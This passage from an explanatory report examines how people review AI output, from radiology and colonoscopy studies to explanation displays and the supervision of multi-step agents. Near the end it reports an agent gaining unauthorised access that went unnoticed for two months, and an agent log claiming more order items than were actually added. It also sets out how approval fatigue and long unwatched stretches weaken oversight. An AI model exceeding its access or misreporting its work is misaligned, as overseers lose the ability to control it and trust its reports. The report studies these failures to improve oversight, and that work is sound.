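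The first reader's opinion can influence the second reader even when the machine's answer is hidden. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the second radiologist at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm can see what the first decided. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. For the two judgments to be independent, the first reader's opinion must therefore also stay hidden until the second reader has committed to one. An interface can enforce that order with a cognitive forcing step.

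### Why people miss rare errors

People who review an accurate machine's output spend most of their time on cases where nothing is wrong, and their attention declines as a result. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

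People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using an experiment that resembled baggage screening. Participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

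Part of it is a sensible response to the odds. Let *p* be the share of cases with a target, *B* the harm that catching one avoids and *K* the harm of a false alarm. To keep total harm as low as possible, a reviewer should report a target only if what they see is more likely with a target than without one by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*K* / *B*)

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the factor is 1 when half of the cases have a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. So people who demand stronger evidence for rare targets make fewer mistakes overall, but they miss more of the targets. Demanding stronger evidence is the wrong policy if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. People also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, so they may not see the evidence at all.

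German screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. Sorting examinations by risk concentrates the cancers in one group. Suppose 1,000 examinations include eight cancers, and the 100 examinations with the highest risk scores contain 80 per cent of those cancers. About one in 16 of the high-risk examinations then shows cancer, compared with about one in 560 of the other 900. Radiologists reading the high-risk group find cancers often enough to stay alert, but those reading the rest have good reason to expect nothing, and each of those examinations has only one reader.

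The same applies to any machine that improves. The break-even condition requires a better reviewer as the machine's accuracy rises. If rarer errors are also harder to notice, *c* falls when it needs to rise. Organisations can counter this by shortening review sessions, mixing the piles, or seeding errors among the real cases so that reviewers have more to find.

### Losing practice and giving up judgment

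Bainbridge's warning about lost practice has some recent support from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software that highlights possible growths helps while it is on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

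In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether routine use of AI affects how well doctors perform colonoscopies without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres began using AI routinely and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. According to Sánchez, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects lost skill, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

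However, this observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes between the two periods could explain the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, or detection may have varied with the season. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline lasts. Doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to being prompted, a habit that practice without the software might quickly reverse.

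Lower unaided detection matters even if a hospital always has the software running, because the doctor also has to find what the software misses. Airlines have faced this problem for decades. According to the *Financial Times* column, they train pilots in how each automatic mode can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then.

Some people stop forming their own judgment. In February 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school called this cognitive surrender. The Straits Times quotes their definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". In their experiments, participants solved reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Participants with the assistant did better than people working alone when it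 was right and worse when it was wrong.

Following a good adviser produces the same pattern, so the gain from right answers is not evidence of surrender. The loss from wrong answers is better evidence, because it means some people accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle they would have solved alone. The puzzles were short enough to check in a minute or two, whereas a reviewer with a forty-page contract is much more tempted to accept the machine's answer.

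Warning people about the danger may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received it unaltered. The course did not prevent this harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced it.

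### Making review worth doing

A person can know all this and still find the work too dull to do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, a set of student tests that an AI had already marked. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, then realised they could not finish. One said the familiar layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits.

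With hindsight, the participants preferred to check only answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and the tests of students who had narrowly failed. What they looked for also affected how they felt. One participant who searched for undeserved points felt bad about only ever lowering students' marks, while another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might have failed by mistake and found the work more satisfying. An employer should notice the difference, because the first strategy catches errors in students' favour and the second catches errors against them.

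The groups described four needs: to understand their role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with others. They then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out an "accept" button for each test, because it would encourage them to regrade everything. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence or added a page for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into 12 points for designers to consider. Nobody used the paper interfaces to catch errors, so the designs are untested.

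Faas and colleagues applied some of these ideas in their three-month study of eight statistics tutors who reviewed students' chats with an AI learning assistant. For the first two months, the tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect. In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors pick chats by length and other criteria | Seven tutors valued the control, but the work stayed repetitive |
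| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat and a comment for the others | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Made some interventions more direct, but students could not reply |
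| Revised assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but not the effect of later comments |

In questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a stronger sense of mastering the task. Their sense of connection to other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though they praised peer sharing in discussion. Faas and colleagues suspect that a little contact made the tutors more aware of how little the task offered. These changes are only suggestive, because the study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of use. It measured the tutors' experience of the work and did not test how many bad explanations they caught.

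Screen design alone could not provide some of what the tutors wanted. One noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite of a problem in another, and several asked for a common standard. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone in charge of the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give a student. Until then, the tutors don't agree on what counts as an error, so *c* and *w* have no fixed meaning for such a task.

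## Designing what the reviewer sees

Even after the people in charge agree on what counts as an error, the screen affects how many errors a reviewer finds. It can show, beside the machine's answer, a confidence score, an explanation, highlighted evidence, alternative answers or a view of the model's inner workings. Designers add these to help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, which would raise the correction rate *c* without raising the wrong-override rate *w*. In several experiments, these additions instead led people to accept more of the machine's answers, both right and wrong, which lowers both rates.

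### A bare answer and a confidence score

A reviewer who sees only an AI's answer has to either redo the task or trust the machine. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with an AI suggesting the answer. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes, which take more effort to check, than in small ones.

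A machine that is much better than people at a task can still help them, though people often use it badly. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with the software's help, while the software alone scored 87.0 per cent. By the team-accuracy formula, the assisted participants overrode at least 14 per cent of the software's right answers.

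A confidence score should help the reviewer decide which answers to check more closely. To do this, it has to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers scored at 80 per cent are right. Neural networks often give badly calibrated scores, so Bansal and colleagues used separate data to correct the scores for the review tasks in their experiment.

The study used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In earlier studies of explanations, the AI had outperformed both people alone and human-AI teams, so researchers could not tell whether an explanation improved people's judgment or merely persuaded them to follow a more accurate AI. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the 50 reviews in each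 set and on 65 per cent of the 20 logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82 per cent for people alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 31 per cent of the AI's errors. The teams showed synergy in all three tasks. They did 20 per cent better than people alone on the logic questions, but only 2 per cent better on the books.

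In both sets of reviews, 7 of the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores were wrong, compared with one of the 25 with the highest. By the break-even condition, a reviewer needs a *c*/*w* above 2.6 to improve on the low-confidence answers and above 24 to improve on the high-confidence ones. So it makes sense to check the low-confidence answers and mostly leave the high-confidence ones alone. But then reviewers will miss the one high-confidence error, since nothing on the screen points to it. The experiment also had no version that showed the answer without the score, so it is unclear how much the score itself contributed.

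### Explanations, highlights and alternative answers

Other participants saw an explanation as well as the score. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, as estimated by LIME, a standard method. For the logic questions, it showed a one- or two-sentence argument, which the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves. An explanation should help when the AI's reason is visibly bad, such as when it rates a review positive because of a sarcastic compliment.

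Adding explanations to the confidence score did not improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, participants who also saw the highlights were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for those who saw only the score, a difference that could easily be chance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, but the average hides both effects. The explanations had made people more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested.

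The exception was the book reviews, where participants with explanations did about 5 per cent better on the AI's errors than those with only the score. Most people could recognise these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less. Explanations failed on the beer reviews even though participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback cannot be the reason. The human-learning reanalysis, by contrast, associated explanations with better results where people got feedback.

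Showing a reviewer alternative answers should keep them from settling on the first plausible one. One book review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and the AI classed it as positive with 62.7 per cent confidence. A reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested a display that highlighted the evidence for both answers in different colours, and an adaptive one that did so only when the AI's confidence was low. With the adaptive display, participants agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they did not get more answers right overall. Most of the low-confidence answers were right, so being more suspicious of them all can lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

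To test better explanations, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrase for each side by hand, and the adaptive display showed these phrases instead of the automatic highlights. Accuracy did not improve significantly, but satisfaction rose. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants with these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the score. A buyer therefore can't rely on a survey of satisfied users as evidence that a display helps them catch errors.

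### How much was left to gain

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that trusting the AI less would have done little to help people who accepted too many wrong answers on the logic questions. The paper separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, which the usual definition of overreliance mixes together.

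They measure the first as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. To judge whether this share is too high or too low, they imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case and always picks the likelier one. Four scores then describe an experiment:

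- *R*₀, the baseline, is what the rational decision-maker scores by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is what the rational decision-maker scores by choosing case by case.
- *B* is what the real participants scored.
- *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the participants did, but on the right occasions.

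The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining the two answers can add. Guo and colleagues express the participants' losses as shares of it:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. The rational decision-maker also follows it 60 times, but chooses well enough to get 90 right. A participant follows it 65 times and gets 69 right, when the best choice of 65 cases would have given 89. Of the 30 right answers that the rational decision-maker gains over always following the AI, the participant loses one by following it too often (a reliance loss of 3 per cent) and 20 by following it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 67 per cent). Helping this participant see which answers to trust could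 therefore gain 20 right answers, while telling them to trust the AI less would gain one at most.

Results on the logic questions were similar. Participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, with or without explanations, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

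The benchmark probably overstates the room for improvement. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the true probabilities, which comes close to letting the rational decision-maker see the answers in advance. The oracle that chose between chess programs had a similar advantage. A more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. Even so, a large discrimination loss does not prove that a different display could remove it, because people may lack the knowledge to tell the cases apart.

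Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. The benchmark was barely above the baseline because people's own answers added almost nothing to the software's, so no display could have produced much synergy. A statement of the software's overall accuracy and a heatmap of influential words led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement.

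### A view of the model's inner workings

Some designers favour models simple enough for a person to see exactly how they produce an answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount, such as $350,000 per bathroom or $1,000 per square foot, and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

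The critical case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its price far too high. Participants who could see these amounts had the information to spot the mistake, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the price. The result was the same in the second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

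Participants who saw the simplest version of the model, which used only two features, understood it better, since they could predict its prices more accurately. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. People can therefore understand how a model works without knowing when to follow it.

The third experiment asked participants to price all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model as

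weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the simplest transparent model and a hidden model with eight features. This time, seeing the model's inner workings did not make people worse at correcting its prediction for the strange apartment.

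In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the price more. When people saw it, showing them the inner workings again did no detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra figures had distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest warning reviewers about unusual cases and hiding the inner workings until someone asks for them.

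The model's inner workings were more useful to the researchers, who had found the weakness by reading the amounts and then constructed an apartment to exploit it. A tester can do the same before anyone uses a system. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that explanations have also helped developers discover that a model had learned a misleading pattern.

There is weaker evidence that such tools help reviewers with individual cases. Fok and Weld cite a few studies in which explanations exposed errors, mainly glaring ones. In an image-classification experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, participants who saw similar example images achieved synergy, but so did those who saw only the model's answer and confidence. The grandmasters' work with AlphaZero's chess patterns did not test whether they could find its errors. Results from a model with at most eight parameters also do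 not carry over easily to a language model with billions, because a reviewer can see only a summary of those and has to decide whether to trust it.

### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing changes when the reviewer sees the machine's answer but leaves its content the same. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals.

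Participants in the forcing conditions had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The last column estimates *w* from the other two, using the team-accuracy formula with *m* = 0.75.

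| Display | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong (*c*) | Estimated *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 28% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 33% |

Forcing more than tripled the correction rate, but participants who had never seen a suggestion still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have lost almost as much by rejecting right suggestions as they gained by rejecting wrong ones. Both groups did far worse than the AI alone. The ratio *c*/*w* was about 0.8 with forcing, and it would have had to be above 3 to improve on this AI.

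None of the three forms was significantly better than the others. Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction also made no clear difference in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Guo and colleagues doubt that result because the people who decided first and those who saw the prediction first differed in how much they could have gained from it.

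Users rate forcing displays worse than simple ones, though the gap is smaller than forcing's reputation suggests. Participants found the forcing displays more complex, rating them 2.95 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the simple ones. They also trusted and liked the forcing displays slightly less, though not significantly so. Across all the displays, participants who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Reviewers who choose their own settings may therefore switch off the step that helps them catch errors.

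The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They counted an answer as correct only if both the ingredient and its substitute were right. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

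### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Instead of making people put in more effort, a designer can reduce the effort a check takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the two, even if they do so unconsciously. In a simple version of their account, let *q* be the chance that the machine is right, *V* what the reviewer gains by catching an error and *k* the effort of a check that would reveal it. The reviewer checks if

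(1 − *q*) × *V* > *k*

Suppose catching an error is worth $5 to the reviewer. A check is then worth up to $1 of effort if one answer in five is wrong, but only up to five cents if one in a hundred is. So checks have to take less effort as the machine improves, or reviewers will stop making them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 340 participants, who solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, participants who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Seeing the path made no detectable difference in the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected one in the medium mazes.

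In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow. A highlighted path is easier to check than a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which the reader has to trace step by step. Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. These results support the cost-benefit account, but checking an explanation shows whether the answer is right more conclusively in a maze than in most tasks. In other tasks, an explanation for a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw.

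Fok and Weld generalize this, claiming that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification.

| Explanation lets people verify the answer | Synergy | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also with only the answer and its confidence | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

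Explanations of the same form can belong to different groups. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the review is positive, because the next paragraph may be critical. An explanation can also verify one answer without being able to verify the opposite one. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that goes through a wall does not prove that the maze has none.

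If people can verify an AI's answers perfectly, even an inaccurate AI helps them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses the right one of 1,000 image categories only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always show whether it is right. People who are 80 per cent accurate alone would accept the right answers and classify the rest themselves, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent.

The pattern in the table is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing which ones had worked could have influenced what they counted as verifiable. A chance to verify is also not enough, since the highlighted path made no detectable difference in the medium mazes, where it saved less effort.

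The claim holds up better for synergy than for error correction in general. The word highlights and the apartment model's fixed amounts did not let people verify an answer, and neither helped. The forcing steps and the warning about the bathrooms did not let people verify an answer either, but both led people to correct more errors. A display can therefore raise *c* just by directing attention to the right place or delaying the answer. Whether the team then beats the machine alone depends on how *w* changes.

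### Explanations from language models

A language model can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the justification may not describe how the model reached the answer. People, too, often find a solution quickly and work out the reasons afterwards. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether the justification describes the model's actual process matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. By this standard, a clause number and an exact quotation help someone reviewing a contract more than a page of reasoning does.

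Language models also make it easy for reviewers to ask for more explanation. In two of the five successful cases in Fok and Weld's table, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of interactive explanations. In another experiment, written arguments about long documents did not let people verify the answer and did not produce synergy. Fok and Weld warn that interaction takes time and can reinforce a person's existing bias.

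Most of these experiments are also too short to show what happens once people get used to a system. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent 13 to 16 minutes on average, and Buçinca and colleagues' about 15. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people came to rely more on AI assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. The article is an argument for policymakers and gives no figures, so it does not establish how large the effect is. But it suggests that a display can look efficient in its first weeks while making reviewers less watchful.

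### One grading screen, designed twice

The grading exercise by Faas and colleagues is a good test case because a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) assigned the marks. Suppose the model decides, for each criterion in the marking scheme, whether a student's answer meets it, and a lecturer reviews these decisions.

The first screen shows the student's answer, the total mark, the model's paragraph justifying it, and a button to accept the mark. The paragraph will usually sound reasonable, but a lecturer who wants to check it has to grade the answer again. The second screen changes five things. The effects in the table are predictions based on experiments on other tasks.

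| Change on the second screen | Expected effect on *c* | Expected effect on *w* | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each point awarded, the student's exact words appear beside the criterion | Up for undeserved points | Down, because a deserved point is easy to confirm | Vasconcelos and colleagues; Fok and Weld |
| For each point withheld, the closest passage appears as a possible case for awarding it | Up for points wrongly withheld | May rise, if weak passages persuade the lecturer | Bansal and colleagues, who found no overall gain |
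| Calibrated confidence puts doubtful decisions first | Up for doubtful decisions, down for confident errors | Down, because the lecturer leaves most confident decisions alone | Bansal and colleagues |
| A warning marks answers that use an unusual method | Up for those answers | Uncertain | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| The lecturer marks doubtful answers before seeing the model's decision | Up | Up | Buçinca and colleagues |

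The first change works better for points awarded than for points withheld. The lecturer can see whether a quoted sentence meets a criterion, but when there is no quotation, the lecturer still has to read the whole answer to confirm that the student never made the point. The quotations also have to be genuine, so ordinary software should confirm that each one appears word for word in the student's answer.

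Asking the lecturer to decide first is useful only for the doubtful cases. The earlier example of sorting cases had 9 errors among 900 easy decisions and 41 among 100 hard ones. If deciding first raises *c* from 0.30 to 0.50 and *w* from 0.02 to 0.05, the lecturer corrects about eight more errors on the hard decisions and introduces about two more, for a net gain of six. On the easy ones, the lecturer corrects about two more and introduces about 27 more, for a net loss of 25.

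## Supervising agents that act in many steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent that buys museum tickets, for example, searches the web, picks a site and a date, fills in a form and pays. Agents are harder to supervise because they take many steps, which can take effect before anyone has looked at them. In the grading example, the lecturer reviews one decision at a time, and no student gets a mark until the lecturer has finished.

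The reviewer has often been doing something else while the agent worked, and has to reconstruct the work from the trace, the record of the agent's steps. A trace can include a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. The reviewer may need all this detail, because a final answer that looks right can rest on an early mistake, such as a wrong date. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the agent never repairs a mistake, it gets the whole task right only about 82 per cent of the time.

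Some steps are also permanent. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, for example. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own AI model, Claude, to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 20 actions an hour takes an irreversible one about every six hours. The 0.8 per cent figure is rough because Claude judged each action from limited context. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it.

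People supervise agents in four main ways, which they often combine:

| Arrangement | When the person can step in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every step | Constant interruptions, so approval becomes routine |
| Approving a plan first | Before the first step | Misses problems that arise during the work |
| Watching and interrupting | During the work | Needs continuous attention and may come too late |
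| Reviewing the finished result | After the last step | Slow to reconstruct, and too late for irreversible steps |

### Approving each action

An agent that waits for approval before every step puts the person in the loop. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", where people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

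The 93 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. An inattentive user who refused 70 requests at random would also accept 93 per cent, but would stop fewer than one harmful action on average. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

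Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an agent's request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that judging a single request requires knowing the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. For example, a command to delete a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent put there ten steps earlier.

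Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. This may be because users come to trust the agent more, or because manual approval is the default and some people need time to find the setting they prefer.

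People also seem to be less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

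### Approving a plan first

A user who approves a plan makes one decision instead of many. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental interface in which the agent proposes a list of steps and the user can edit it before the agent acts. According to the paper, this might help because users can add what they know about how to do the task, may plan better than the agent in some fields, and can more easily follow progress without watching closely once they have seen the plan. For the museum tickets, a user could tell the agent to buy only from the museum's own website, which is a form of anticipatory supervision.

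These reasons are hypotheses, and a plan can't resolve questions that nobody foresaw. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 completed pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

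The aquarium task went wrong in ways the plan did not show. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Residency affects the price, but only two people noticed the assumption. Asking users about every such choice in advance would exhaust them, and many choices come up only after the agent has opened the website.

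Some evidence suggests that people and agents do better together than agents do alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that earlier studies of three similar systems, Magentic-UI, Cocoa and CowPilot, found this. Cocoa lets a person and an agent plan and carry out a task together, and CowPilot lets them share the work of navigating websites. These results do not establish synergy, which also requires the team to do better than the person alone.

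The same review also describes drawbacks. Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction. In Collaborative Gym, a test environment for joint work, communication errors occurred in 65 per cent of the cases with real users. Another study found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. One possible reason is that users treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, as some experienced software developers did in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Approving a good plan can then make a person less likely to check whether the agent followed it.

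### Watching and interrupting

A person who watches the agent is "on the loop", and can let routine steps pass and save their attention for problems. Experienced Claude Code users seem to move towards this arrangement. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of its turns (a turn is the work it does between user messages), while more experienced people did so in around 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that these experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

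That is plausible, but interruptions are only an indirect sign of good oversight. Of the interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 per cent also holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about three turns out of 100. Nobody knows how often they should have. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

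An agent can reduce how much people need to watch it by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that confidently makes a wrong assumption has no reason to ask.

Watching an agent works best when its tasks are short. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. In the aquarium experiment, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

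Watching also becomes impractical with many agents. If a person checks 50 agents in turn for one minute each, every agent goes unwatched for 49 minutes at a time. An agent that takes 20 actions an hour will take about 16 in that time, and the person cannot prevent any of them.

### Reading the trace afterwards

Someone can still review the result of an agent's work even if nobody watched the agent do it. Faas and colleagues expect this asynchronous supervision to become more common as agents spread. The delay before anyone notices a problem can be long. One of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access in June 2026, and the company learned of it only in August.

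Participants in the first experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The researchers therefore designed three shorter summaries and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first experiment. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met.

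For each design, participants judged two wrong results and one right one. They could answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Correct on wrong results | Correct on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

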